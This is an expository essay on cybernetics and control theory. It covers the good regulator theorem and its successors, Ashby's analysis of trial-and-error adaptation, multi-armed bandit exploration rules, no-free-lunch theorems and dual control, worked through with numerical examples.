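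A regulator with a memory of earlier errors can also remove a lasting error completely. It keeps increasing the heat while the room is too cold, then holds it steady once the error is gone. In a steady draught, the room returns to exactly 20 degrees, although it has to cool down first. This is the simplest case of the internal model principle in control theory. Under this principle, as summarised in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates them. For a steady draught, the copy is a single stored number. The classical proof covers linear systems whose rules do not change over time, and extending it to nonlinear systems requires further assumptions.

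### What each bit can buy

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put an upper limit on what a measurement can contribute. They measured success by how far control reduces the entropy of a system's state, which is Shannon's *H* applied to the states the system may be in. In one step of control,

Δ*H*(with measurement) ≤ Δ*H*(without measurement) + *I*.

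A regulator that measures first can reduce a system's entropy by at most the largest reduction possible without measuring, plus *I*, the information that the measurement carries about the system's state. Each bit of information from the measurement therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to be heads or tails, and the regulator can either turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the regulator cannot reduce the 1 bit of uncertainty. If it can look, it turns the coin over whenever it sees tails, so the coin always ends up heads. If its view is blurred and correct only 90 per cent of the time, looking provides about 0.53 bits of information. After the regulator acts on what it sees, the coin is heads with a probability of 0.9, which leaves an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The reduction is again about 0.53 bits, which equals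 the limit. A regulator that could set the coin to heads whichever way it lay would need no measurement. The term for control without measurement covers such cases, including the shutters.

The inequality bounds how much uncertainty a regulator can remove, but it doesn't determine which states are good. A variable can have low entropy and still be outside its acceptable limits. For example, a dead cow in a cold store has a steadier temperature than a live one, but that temperature is too low for a cow to survive.

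When a system is unstable, the regulator needs information at a steady rate. Take a quantity *x* that follows

*x*(next) = *ax* + *u*,

where *u* is the regulator's push and *a* is greater than 1, so that any deviation grows by a factor of *a* in each step if nothing opposes it. Suppose the regulator knows only that *x* lies in some interval. One step later, that interval is *a* times as wide. A message of *R* bits can cut it into 2^*R* equal parts and say which part contains *x*. The regulator's uncertainty shrinks only if 2^*R* is greater than *a*, or

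*R* > log₂ *a* bits per step.

This is the data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved in several versions around 2000. For *a* = 3, the minimum is about 1.58 bits per step. With only 1 bit, the uncertainty grows by a factor of 3/2 in each step, whatever pushes the regulator chooses, so it goes from 1 centimetre to about 58 centimetres in ten steps. With 2 bits, the uncertainty is multiplied by 3/4 in each step and falls below a millimetre in the same ten steps. In a linear system with several unstable patterns of motion, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors.

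A stable system needs no information to return to rest, since its deviations die away by themselves. The theorem assumes that *a* and the effect of the regulator's push are already known, so it covers only the information the regulator must keep receiving about *x*. Learning to stabilise a system with unknown rules is a separate and harder problem.

### Whether a good regulator must be a model

These limits concern the amount of information, but not the form it takes inside the regulator. Conant and Ashby claimed that it must take the form of a model. They thought this had practical consequences for anyone designing a regulator, and concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

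Their proof assumes that the system produces events *S*, such as the six possible drops in temperature, with fixed probabilities. For each event, the regulator assigns a probability to each possible response *R*. The event and response together determine an outcome *Z*, here the temperature of the room. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z* as small as possible.

All the responses that an optimal regulator makes to a given event must lead to the same outcome. Suppose a regulator sometimes answers a 2-degree drop with low heat, giving 20 degrees, and sometimes with no heat, giving 18. If 20 degrees is the more common temperature overall, always answering with low heat would make the temperatures more unequal in frequency, which lowers the entropy. If 18 is more common, always answering with no heat would lower it, and if the two are equally common, either change would. The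 regulator is therefore not optimal. Since an optimal regulator's responses to an event all lead to the same outcome, we can keep one response for each event and drop the others without loss. This gives a mapping from events to responses, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a mapping a model of the system.

In the heated room, the mapping is off, off, low, low, high, high. This is a sensible policy, but it is strange to call it a model, because the heater's setting does not distinguish a drop of 4 from a drop of 5, and nothing in the regulator predicts what a different setting would do. The proof shows that the simplest optimal regulator does not need to act at random. It also assumes that the regulator's responses can depend on the event, so it cannot show how the regulator gets that information.

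Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, but called these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth (2021) went further in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He thought the paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper, because "making a model" normally means reconstructing the values of the system's variables. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, an online commentary prompted by his post, calls the main result correct but trivial. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the mapping may assign the same action to every state. For example, a regulator that always keeps the shutters closed satisfies the theorem perfectly but contains no information about the draught.

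These objections refute the title but not the idea behind it, and several people have tried to find conditions under which the idea is true. Wentworth argues that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to build a model. In his version, the regulator receives data about the system and must store what it needs before it learns its task. If it knew the task in advance, it could store just the right response. But if the task could be any of a sufficiently varied set, the smallest store that always permits the best response has to hold the probabilities of the system's possible states. So a record of passes and failures was enough for the machine that searched for 20 degrees only as long as its goal stayed the same.

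Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, change the meaning of "model" to get a theorem that covers every good regulator. They consider a regulator and its environment together, and mark some of their joint states as good. The regulator counts as good if there is a set of joint states, all of them good, that the pair never leaves once it starts there. An observer can then interpret the regulator's internal state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it in that set. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives signals, much as a person's would after ruling out possibilities.

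The theorem is general because its conditions are weak. Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so only one belief, that things are somewhere in the good set. They contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Both have models in the theorem's sense, and the theorem does not distinguish the doorstop's trivial model from a substantial one. The observer also chooses what to count as the regulator, its goal and its beliefs. This makes the theorem useful for describing regulators, but the theorem does not set a minimum amount of information they must hold.

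Ruffini tries to quantify the information a regulator needs. He measures regulation by Δ, the number of bits by which the shortest program describing the system's output is shorter with the regulator on than with it off. The information the regulator shares with its world, *M*, is the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. He shows that, under a prior that gives shorter programs more weight, the probability of a particular world and regulator, given the regulated output, is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). Each bit by which *M* falls short of Δ halves this limit.

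Even when the limit is low, a regulator that shares almost no information with its machine is still possible. For example, a very complicated machine might have an "off" button, and its regulator might only press that button. The output changes from complicated to blank, so Δ is large, but the regulator is so simple that it can share almost no information with the machine. Ruffini's probability depends only on the blank output, which a machine that never did anything would explain more simply. Once we have seen the machine running without the regulator, we can rule out that explanation, and the button-presser is quite plausible again.

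### Agents that must reach many goals

The most informative successor considers many goals instead of one. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider an agent that receives a goal and then chooses actions in an environment with a finite number of states. The rules of the environment stay the same, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal may require the agent to achieve several things in order, and its depth *n* is the number of things in the longest such sequence. The agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate relative to an ideal agent.

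Their theorem is that anyone who can question such an agent can work out the environment's rules from its choices. Let *P* be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. The estimate obtained from the agent differs from *P* by at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at a depth of *n* = 101 and at most about 0.024 at *n* = 1,001.

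The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. The agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most *k* times in a hundred pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door opens more than *k* times. A good agent presses blue for *k* = 10 and red for *k* = 60. It switches at a value of *k* close to 30, so a questioner who has never seen the door can estimate the probability from its choices. An agent that pressed blue at *k* = 60 would almost certainly fail, so a competent agent's choices must carry this information.

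However, Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal that must be met at the very next step and yet contain no information about the probabilities. Like the heater example, this result shows that a narrow regulator can succeed without a model. The need for a model grows with the range and length of the tasks.

They also tested the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For every goal depth they tried, the agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. This suggests that the conclusion does not depend on the agent being competent at everything, although one small artificial environment is limited evidence.

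Two later papers adjust the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the full state. The second extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. An animal with poor senses may therefore need a model only of the differences that show up in its essential variables and its other observations.

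Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that a suboptimal policy that chooses using only the current state and the goal must fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. The proof does not cover policies that also use the history. They propose testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and *n* = 100, their limit on the error is about 0.02, compared with 0.07 from the original theorem. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input to certify a transition, so it is more useful for checking what an agent knows than for discovering unknown rules. It also allows an agent to succeed with a wrong model of parts of the world that its tasks never involve, which is surely the usual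 condition of animals and people.

A system needs information about its environment, but how much depends on what it has to do. None of these theorems concerns where the information comes from, so an agent could have inherited all of it.

### What watching cannot supply

Some systems start with the information they need. The body regulates blood sugar without trial and error by the individual, because the relevant facts about livers and kidneys stayed much the same long enough for natural selection to build them in. The claim that a system begins in ignorance therefore holds for new problems, such as a particular fire, a rewired switch or a monkey's crossed nerves, but not for old, stable ones. Richens and colleagues similarly infer that an agent will have to do some of its learning while it operates if nobody can feasibly model its environment in advance.

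A system might still get some of the missing information by watching, but watching cannot always show which of two things drives the other. An animal can learn by watching that dark clouds come before rain. Suppose, though, that it watches two lamps, A and B. Both are on 45 per cent of the time, both are off 45 per cent of the time, and each is on alone 5 per cent of the time. Perhaps A drives B through a slightly faulty connection, or perhaps B drives A. Both arrangements produce exactly these frequencies, so watching for longer would only make the animal's estimates of them more precise. If the animal switches A on, B will be on 90 per cent of the time in the first arrangement and 50 per cent in the second. A few such trials would usually be enough to tell the arrangements apart.

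Richens and colleagues use a similar case to show the limits of their own theorem. When two parts of the environment vary together, an agent generally cannot tell from the probabilities of the next state which part influences the other. It can still plan for any goal using those probabilities alone. It needs to know the direction of influence only if it must cope with changes to the environment itself, such as a cut wire between the lamps.

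Regulation makes this problem worse, because a good regulator hides the effects of its own actions. Imagine a newcomer to a house where the heater always adds exactly as much warmth as the draught takes away. The temperature is

*T* = 20 + *c*(*h* − *d*),

where *h* is the heater's setting in degrees, *d* is the strength of the draught, and *c* is 1 if both work as expected. But *h* always equals *d*, so *T* is always 20, whatever the value of *c*. Years of records would fit *c* = 0 equally well, which would mean that the walls keep out every draught and the heater is disconnected. The newcomer would see the heater working harder in cold weather and no relation at all between heating and room temperature. Turning the heater off when *d* = 4 would settle the matter at once, since the room would either fall to 16 degrees or stay at 20.

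Passive observation can succeed when regulation is imperfect. If the heater sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the weather, the newcomer can learn from the failures what he would have learned by turning it off himself. A regulator that acts on errors also leaves small variations in temperature, which may contain some information about the heater if the observer knows enough about how the regulator works. A system can also benefit from a trial it did not perform. If a previous occupant once turned the heater off and wrote down what happened, the newcomer can read the note.

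The last step of the argument is close to true by definition, because a system that has learned all it can from what it inherited, saw and was told can learn more only from the results of its own actions. Depending on the case, it may still lack information it needs. The newcomer to the perfectly heated house does, and can get that information only by doing something that will let the room go cold if the heater matters.

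## How many trials it takes

The newcomer to the perfectly heated house needed only one trial because his question had only two possible answers. Other problems have so many possible answers that a search certain to succeed eventually can still take too long to be useful. Ashby raised this difficulty against his own theory in *Design for a Brain*, writing that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure".

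Ashby began with an animal that has to cope with several environments using a single arrangement of its nervous system. This is possible in principle, since a snake's way of moving suits both undergrowth and water. In one run of the homeostat, Ashby reversed a link by hand from time to time, and the machine kept changing until it reached a setting that was stable with the link either way round. By luck, the second position of the switch worked. But suppose that a setting has one chance in ten of suiting any given environment, and that the machine takes a second on average to find one for a single environment. The chance of a setting suiting *N* environments is 1 in 10^*N*, so the search takes 10^(*N* − 1) seconds. That is 100 seconds for three environments, which might be tolerable, but more than three billion centuries for twenty.

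Working faster hardly helps, because a machine a million times as fast could handle only six more environments in the same time. Each trial must also last long enough for its effect on the essential variables to show, which is why the homeostat's switches moved only every two or three seconds. Holding each of its 390,625 combinations for three seconds would take about two weeks, and a homeostat of a hundred units would have 25^100 combinations, or about 10^140. Ashby concluded that a brain built as a magnified homeostat would have practically no chance of adapting. Yet nearly every infant acquires an adult's skills within twenty years, so his account up to that point had left something out.

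### A thousand parts

To find what was missing, Ashby compared three ways a system of *N* parts might become stable. In all three, each part has the same chance *p* of finding a stable setting in any one second. The table gives the average waits for 1,000 parts when *p* is 1/2.

| Arrangement | Average wait | 1,000 parts, *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| All parts must succeed in the same second | 1/*p*^*N* | 2^1,000 seconds, about 3 × 10^291 centuries |
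| Each part starts when the one before it has succeeded | *N*/*p* | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes |
| All parts search at once and each keeps its own success | grows with the logarithm of *N* | about 11 seconds |

The last figure is so small because the number of unsettled parts halves every second. About 500 remain after one second, 250 after two, and one after ten. The slowest part takes 11.3 seconds on average to settle.

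Ashby printed "about 8 minutes" and about half a second for the two fast cases. He seems to have multiplied by *p* where his own formulas divide by it. He also took the third wait to be of the order of 1/*p*, which is the average wait for a single part, although the third case lasts until the slowest of a thousand parts succeeds. Neither error affects the argument, because the first number is so large.

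The contrast is also large with only ten parts. Ashby imagined someone watching traffic and noting the last digit of each number-plate, hoping to see 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. If ten consecutive cars must show the digits in order, the average wait is ten billion cars. If the watcher may wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, the average is 100 cars. (Ashby said about fifty, but each digit takes ten cars on average.) If the watcher may tick off the digits in any order, the average is about 29. Crystals grow in a similar way. The smallest visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into place at once, but a single molecule can join a crystal that has already begun to form.

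### What the fast arrangements need

Trial and error can build on partial success only if something registers it. The watcher can tick off a 0 because he recognises it as useful before the other nine digits have appeared. The machine with sixteen settings and one lamp had no such signal, since three correct switches looked the same as none. According to a summary in Ashby's journal, reproduced on ashby.info, an animal can adapt progressively only if it has more than one essential variable. An animal that feels cold and hunger separately can solve one problem and keep working on the other. If a single signal of distress covered both, the animal would keep searching after it found warmth, and the search could change the behaviour that had warmed it.

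The system must also keep each partial success unchanged through later trials. If the digits already found were lost whenever a car had a wrong digit, the watcher would again need ten correct cars in a row.

A set of completely separate ultrastable systems meets all these requirements. Ashby called them *iterated* systems, and took an example from the zoologist George Parker's experiments on a sea-anemone. Parker alternately offered meat and filter paper soaked in meat juice to one side of the animal's mouth. It accepted both for eight or ten trials, then began to reject the paper. When he moved to the other side of the mouth, the animal accepted the paper again until it learned to reject it there too. A collection of such systems can be partly adapted, as a puppy is while it grows steadier on its legs, whereas a single homeostat is either adapted or not. Each later success in the collection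 adds to the earlier ones.

In a system where every part affects every other, a part that is still searching disturbs those that have found a solution. For the same reason, the homeostat lost its old solution when it found a new one, whereas a child who learns two times three still remembers two times two. Finding the old solution again took the homeostat as long as it had the first time.

Ashby worked out in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1956) what happens when a system of this kind keeps correcting its faults one at a time. It settles at a certain fraction of parts correct, and drifts back if it happens to do better. The more parts are already right, the more a correction can spoil. A simple model gives the fraction. Suppose that each attempt to correct a wrong part succeeds half the time, but also resets four other parts at random. The attempt itself gains half a part on average.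 If a fraction *f* of the other parts is right, resetting four of them changes the number right by 4(1/2 − *f*). The gain and the loss balance when

1/2 + 4(1/2 − *f*) = 0,

which gives *f* = 5/8. A large system would hover around 62.5 per cent correct for as long as anyone cared to watch. If each correction reset ten other parts, it would hover around 55 per cent, barely better than chance.

### Temporary independence

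Complete separation would make adaptation fast, but it would also make many kinds of behaviour impossible. The tongue and the jaw, for example, cannot learn to chew as two unconnected systems. Too much connection is also a fault, as in Ashby's example of a learner-driver who can only just keep the car in the middle of the road and steers towards the pavement whenever he changes gear. He improves partly by learning to steer independently of the hand that changes gear.

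Ashby's solution was to let the connections come and go. Many variables in his later systems are *part-functions*, which stay constant at some times and change at others. A variable passes on no disturbance while it is constant, so the parts on either side of it can't affect each other through it until it moves again. Ashby pointed to the physiologist Charles Sherrington's work on dogs whose spinal cords had been cut off from their brains. A weak reflex from the tail could leave the stepping reflex undisturbed, and two reflexes that had no effect on each other when both were weak could interfere when either was strong. The 1960 edition of Ashby's book has a chapter called "Temporary Independence".

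The architect Christopher Alexander devised an example that shows how much a little separation can achieve. According to *Buildings and Cities*, he made substantial use of Ashby's 1952 book. Dialectrix's *Christopher Alexander* gives the example's rules in a computer program. There are a hundred lights, and each light that is on has an even chance of going off in the next second. A light that is off has an even chance of coming back on if at least one light connected to it is on, and otherwise stays off. A lit light represents a fault, so the system has adapted when all hundred are off.

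If all 100 lights are connected to one another, they must all go off in the same second, which takes 2^100 seconds on average, or about 4 × 10^22 years. With no connections, the last light goes off after about 8 seconds. If the lights form ten separate groups of ten, each group takes about 17 minutes on average, and the slowest group takes about 50 minutes. So a system can have a lot of interaction within its groups and still adapt within an hour.

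Alexander's groups are fixed in advance, whereas a brain has to sort its own reactions into groups. Ashby looked for an efficient way to do this and did not find one. He estimated that if a brain sends each new reaction to a random place, it needs about *r*² places for *r* reactions to avoid overlaps. Even then, a hundred reactions scattered over 10,000 places have about a 39 per cent chance that at least two will share a place. In 1957 Ashby noted that random dispersion would not separate the reactions well enough to be useful.

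Ashby decided that corrections must be selective, changing only the parts that caused the error. One way is to mark recently active parts temporarily and change only the marked parts. He noted that other people were already building machines on this principle, including SNARC, computer scientist Marvin Minsky's learning machine. Selective correction saves an enormous number of trials, but it requires a channel that brings information about which parts to change, and Ashby thought that no general principle could replace that channel.

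The environment also has to allow this. Ashby wrote in 1953 that a trial can contain smaller trials only if these are functionally disconnected while they are going on. If the throttle and the brakes of a train affected each other, the driver could not learn them separately, however his brain was organised. In *Adaptation in the multistable system*, a chapter of the 1960 edition, Ashby distinguishes environments whose parts interact a great deal from those whose parts interact little, and says that he can dismiss the first kind briefly. This restricts his solution, but it is also a plausible description of life, since an intelligence test also becomes harder as its components become more numerous and more connected.

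Sometimes another agent divides a task into stages when the environment does not. Ashby distinguished environments that contain a teacher from those that do not. A bear left alone with roller skates would hardly ever skate by accident, but a trainer can reward it first for standing up, then for standing on the skates, and then for moving. In 1961 Ashby noted that knowing intermediate goals could shorten a search "fabulously".

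### Choosing the next trial

All these searches pick the next trial blindly. A learner can often do better by using what earlier trials suggested. Mathematicians have worked out how much better for a standard problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The learner has several actions, or "arms", each with a fixed but unknown average reward, and on each trial it sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The goal is to keep regret low, meaning the total reward the learner loses compared with always choosing the best arm.

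Suppose arm A has paid out on 600 of 1,000 trials and arm B on 5 of 10. A looks better, but B may have been unlucky. There are four well-known rules for deciding what to try next.

With occasional random choice, the learner usually takes the arm with the best record, but with some small probability it picks any arm at random. If that probability is 10 per cent, it would try B on 5 per cent of trials. If the probability never falls, the learner goes on wasting trials long after it is clear which arm is best. *Asymptotic Behavior of Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies* (2015) describes how the statistician Herbert Robbins avoided this in his early work on the problem. Under his rule, the learner takes the arm that appears best except at certain forced trials, which become increasingly rare. The average reward then tends to that of the best arm.

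An optimistic learner works out the highest success rate each arm could plausibly have, then tries the arm with the highest such rate. In its simplest form, the optimistic rule kl-UCB, from *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012), would put this upper limit at about 0.93 for B and only 0.66 for A, so the learner tries B. Either B does well and the learner has found a better arm, or B does badly, its upper limit drops, and the learner chooses it less often.

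Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, has the learner sample from its beliefs. For each arm, the learner draws a success rate at random, in proportion to how probable it believes each rate to be, and then tries the arm with the highest draw. If it began by regarding all success rates as equally likely, it now believes that B has about a 25 per cent chance of being the better arm, so it tries B about a quarter of the time. That share shrinks automatically as evidence against B accumulates.

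A learner that maximises expected information gain picks the trial it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Here that is B again, because an arm's eleventh trial gives far more information about it than its 1,001st. But a learner using only this rule would keep trying B even if all ten of B's trials had failed, and in the long run it would divide its trials about evenly between the two arms. For use in control, the rule has to weigh information against reward.

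Seeking information can nevertheless succeed where optimism and Thompson sampling do badly. Suppose a reward lies behind one of sixteen doors, and a notice gives the number of the right door. Reading the notice takes one trial and earns no reward. An optimistic learner never reads it, because any unopened door could hold the reward. Thompson sampling never reads it either, because it picks a door that could be right and acts as if it were, which means opening it. Both need 8.5 trials on average to find the reward. A learner that seeks information reads the notice first, because the notice provides 4 bits and opening a door provides only about 0.34. It then gets the reward on its second trial.

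No rule can do away with the cost of exploration in a bandit problem altogether. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on regret, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give for rewards that are simply yes or no. Take two arms, a better one that succeeds with probability *b* and a worse one that succeeds with probability *w*. Let *R*(*n*) be the average regret after *n* trials. Then

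lim inf *R*(*n*)/ln *n* ≥ (*b* − *w*)/kl(*w*, *b*) as *n* → ∞,

where ln is the natural logarithm and

kl(*w*, *b*) = *w* ln(*w*/*b*) + (1 − *w*) ln[(1 − *w*)/(1 − *b*)].

kl measures how easily results from one arm can be told apart from results typical of the other. The bound applies only to strategies whose average number of trials of an inferior arm grows more slowly than any positive power of *n* on every such bandit. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) uses the term "uniformly efficient" for an equivalent condition. Without this condition the theorem would be false, since a learner that always chose A would have no regret whenever A was better.

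For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, kl(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204, so the regret must eventually grow at least as fast as 4.9 ln *n*. This bound strictly applies only in the long run, but it is a useful guide to finite cases. At 10,000 trials it gives a regret of about 45, or about 450 trials of the worse arm. At a million trials it gives only about 680 trials of the worse arm. A learner that kept choosing at random 10 per cent of the time would have tried the worse arm about 50,000 times by then.

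The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on an option too early. Suppose the learner abandons B after *m* trials because its results were poor. If B were slightly better than A, it would still have a chance of roughly e^(−*m* × kl) of producing results this poor, and the learner would then keep losing for the rest of the *n* trials. The expected loss from that mistake is proportional to *n* × e^(−*m* × kl). To stop this loss from growing with *n*, the learner must try B about (ln *n*)/kl times before abandoning it.

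It takes many more trials to tell similar arms apart. With rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the bound at 10,000 trials corresponds to about 18 trials of the worse arm. With rates of 0.55 and 0.5, it corresponds to about 1,800, although each of these loses much less expected reward. For yes-or-no rewards, kl-UCB and Thompson sampling both match the bound in the long run. Another rule could therefore improve on them only in the short run, or by using knowledge about the arms that the theorem does not assume.

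### Where no rule helps

A bandit with two arms is a fairly easy problem, because there is little to search and every trial of an arm is evidence about its average payoff. A combination lock with ten wheels of ten digits each is much harder, because it has ten billion combinations and opens only when all ten digits are right. A thief who never repeats a combination needs about five billion trials on average, which would take nearly 160 years at one trial a second.

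None of the four rules would help him. Until the lock opens, every trial has the same result, so nothing he sees can guide his next choice. Any rule he follows amounts to a list of combinations he could have written down before he started. If all combinations are equally likely, every list without repetitions takes the same number of trials on average. Optimism, Thompson sampling and the search for information all reduce to not trying the same combination twice.

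If each wheel clicked when it reached the right digit, he would need 5.5 trials per wheel on average, or 55 in all. The click lets him recognise and keep each partial success, which changes the problem from Ashby's impossible arrangement to one of Ashby's fast ones.

A task with only one reward, at the very end, can still take few trials if the learner can tell how far it has got. Suppose there are twenty rooms in a row, each with two doors. One door leads to the next room, the other leads back to the start, and the only reward lies beyond the last room. A learner that picks doors at random needs 2^20 attempts on average, or just over a million. A learner that recognises the rooms and remembers which doors failed makes at most one mistake in each, so it needs no more than 21 attempts. Optimism works very well here because it sends the learner through doors it has not tried. If all the rooms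 looked alike and the learner could not tell when it had gone back to the start, the row would be a combination lock again.

David Wolpert and William Macready generalised the thief's difficulty in "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" (1997). Let *X* be a finite set of possible trials, *Y* a finite set of possible results, and *f* a function that assigns a result to each trial. A search algorithm chooses each new trial on the basis of the earlier ones and their results, and never repeats a trial. Let *d* be any sequence of *m* results. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

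Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every function from *X* to *Y*. If all functions are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has the same chance of getting any particular sequence of results, and the same average performance on any measure that depends only on those results.

A case with three settings, each of which either works or fails, shows why. There are 2³ = 8 possible functions. Any algorithm that tests two different settings will find a working one for exactly six of the eight functions, whether or not it uses the first result to choose the second setting. When every function counts equally, the result of testing one setting is no evidence about the others.

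The usual reply, like Ashby's remark about constraint, is that real environments have structure, so not all functions are equally likely. For example, if a dial has 100 settings and each one works or fails, there are 2^100 possible functions from settings to results. But if the dial controls the strength of a heater, and works at every setting above some unknown point and at none below it, only 101 of those functions are possible, including the ones in which every setting works or none does. A learner that starts in the middle and keeps halving the remaining range finds the point in at most seven trials, whereas one that works up from the bottom may need a hundred. Halving the range has no advantage when averaged over all 2^100 functions.

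In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all algorithms perform equally over a set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that rearranging the results among the trials in any way gives another function in the set. Combination locks meet this condition, because moving the one working combination gives another lock, but the heater dials do not, because most rearrangements destroy the order.

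So the theorem is no argument against learning in an orderly world, but a learner that knows the world is orderly still doesn't know which kind of order to assume. If the heater's settings were wired to the dial at random, a learner that halved the range could discard the only setting that worked. Trials can sometimes expose a wrong assumption, but the learner has to assume something before its first result can be evidence about any other setting. An animal may inherit useful assumptions, as *Stentor* inherits the order of its responses.

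## When a trial disturbs what is to be controlled

Trying a wrong combination leaves a lock as it was, but trying a wrong setting on a running furnace makes the furnace too hot or too cold, and the next trial has to start from there. A system that learns while it works has this problem all the time, because its trials act on the same environment that affects its essential variables. Later control can often correct the harm, but the system still has to weigh that harm against the information gained from the trial.

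### Steering and learning with the same action

In *Dual control theory. I*, Feldbaum (1960) called control *dual* when each action both steers the system and yields information about it. The action that steers best now is often not the most informative one.

Suppose that a machine's output *y* depends on the input *u* that its operator chooses:

*y* = *bu* + *e*,

where *b* is the gain, the amount by which the output rises for each unit of input, and *e* is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The operator wants an output of 1 but does not know the gain. Her estimate of it is 1, also with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is then

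(*u* − 1)² + *u*² + 1.

The first term is the miss she would expect if her estimate were right. The second comes from her uncertainty about the gain and grows with the size of the input. The third is the noise. After the trial, the variance of the gain falls from 1 to 1/(1 + *u*²), so she learns more from larger inputs.

| Input | Expected squared error now | Variance of the gain afterwards | Expected squared error next time |
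|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (cautious) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.49 |
| 1 (estimate taken as true) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| 2 (probing) | 6 | 0.2 | 1.29 |

The last column assumes that the noise and her beliefs follow normal distributions, and that next time she picks the input with the smallest expected error. How much she should probe depends on how many more times she will use the machine. If she will use it only once more, an input of 0.5 is best. If she learns only from this first trial and then keeps using the machine, the cautious input is the best of the three for up to seven later uses, an input of 1 for 8 to 30, and the probe from 31 onwards.

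Feldbaum's problem can be solved exactly in principle, by treating the operator's estimate and its variance as part of the system's state and working backwards from the last trial to find the best input for every state, but there are too many possible states of belief to do this in practice. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study the same model with several inputs and gains, and trace work on it back to the economist Edward Prescott in 1972. They prove that a best policy exists when inputs and costs have no upper limit, but only after replacing the normally distributed noise with a simpler substitute that has the same mean and variance. It is still not known how close this modified problem is to the original. Most practical methods approximate the solution, often by adding some probing to an ordinary controller.

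### Caution that shuts off learning

If the estimated gain is *m* and its variance is *P*, the input with the smallest expected error is

*u* = *m*/(*m*² + *P*).

The more uncertain the operator is, the smaller the input she applies, and she learns so little from a small input that she stays uncertain. With *m* = 1 and *P* = 100, the formula gives an input of about 0.01, and the trial reduces the variance only from 100 to about 99.

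If *m* is 0, the cautious input is zero and learning stops. This happens when the gain is equally likely to be +1 or −1, as with a heater that may be wired the wrong way round. Any input is as likely to hurt as to help, so the operator does nothing, sees only noise, and has the same beliefs the next day. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) gives an example in which a controller that learns from its observations, but never chooses an input to gain information, would neither act nor learn for the whole period.

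A single probe with an input of 2 would get her unstuck. Its expected squared error is 6, compared with 2 for doing nothing, but the output will be near +2 or near −2, which usually reveals the sign. Her expected squared error on each later trial then falls from 2 to about 1.07, so after five of them the total reduction exceeds the extra error from the probe.

### Good control hides the system

It is also hard to learn from a controller that already works well. No one could tell from the records of the perfectly heated house whether the heater worked, because the records lacked what control engineers call *persistent excitation*. A system has persistent excitation if its inputs and states keep varying in enough independent ways for every unknown quantity to be determined from the data.

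Take a deviation *x* that follows

*x*(next) = *ax* + *bu* + noise,

and a controller that always sets *u* = −0.7*x*. The deviation then follows *x*(next) = (*a* − 0.7*b*)*x* + noise, so the data can reveal only the combination *a* − 0.7*b*. If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 1, this is 0.5. If *a* is 1.9 and *b* is 2, it is also 0.5. No amount of data collected under this rule can separate the two systems, yet strengthening the rule to *u* = −2*x* would leave the first stable and make the second violently unstable. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, give the general form of this example. For any linear system under its optimal control rule, there are other systems that produce exactly the same data under that rule.

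The usual remedy is to add a small random wiggle to the input. If its variance is 0.01 and the noise has a variance of 1, the wiggle raises the variance of *x* by 1 per cent when *b* is 1 and by 4 per cent when *b* is 2. After a thousand steps, the controller can estimate *b* with a standard error of about 0.3, small enough to distinguish 1 from 2. The controller can shrink the wiggle as its estimates improve, but can't remove it too soon. Even with the best schedule, regret on this kind of problem grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, much faster than the logarithmic growth for bandits.

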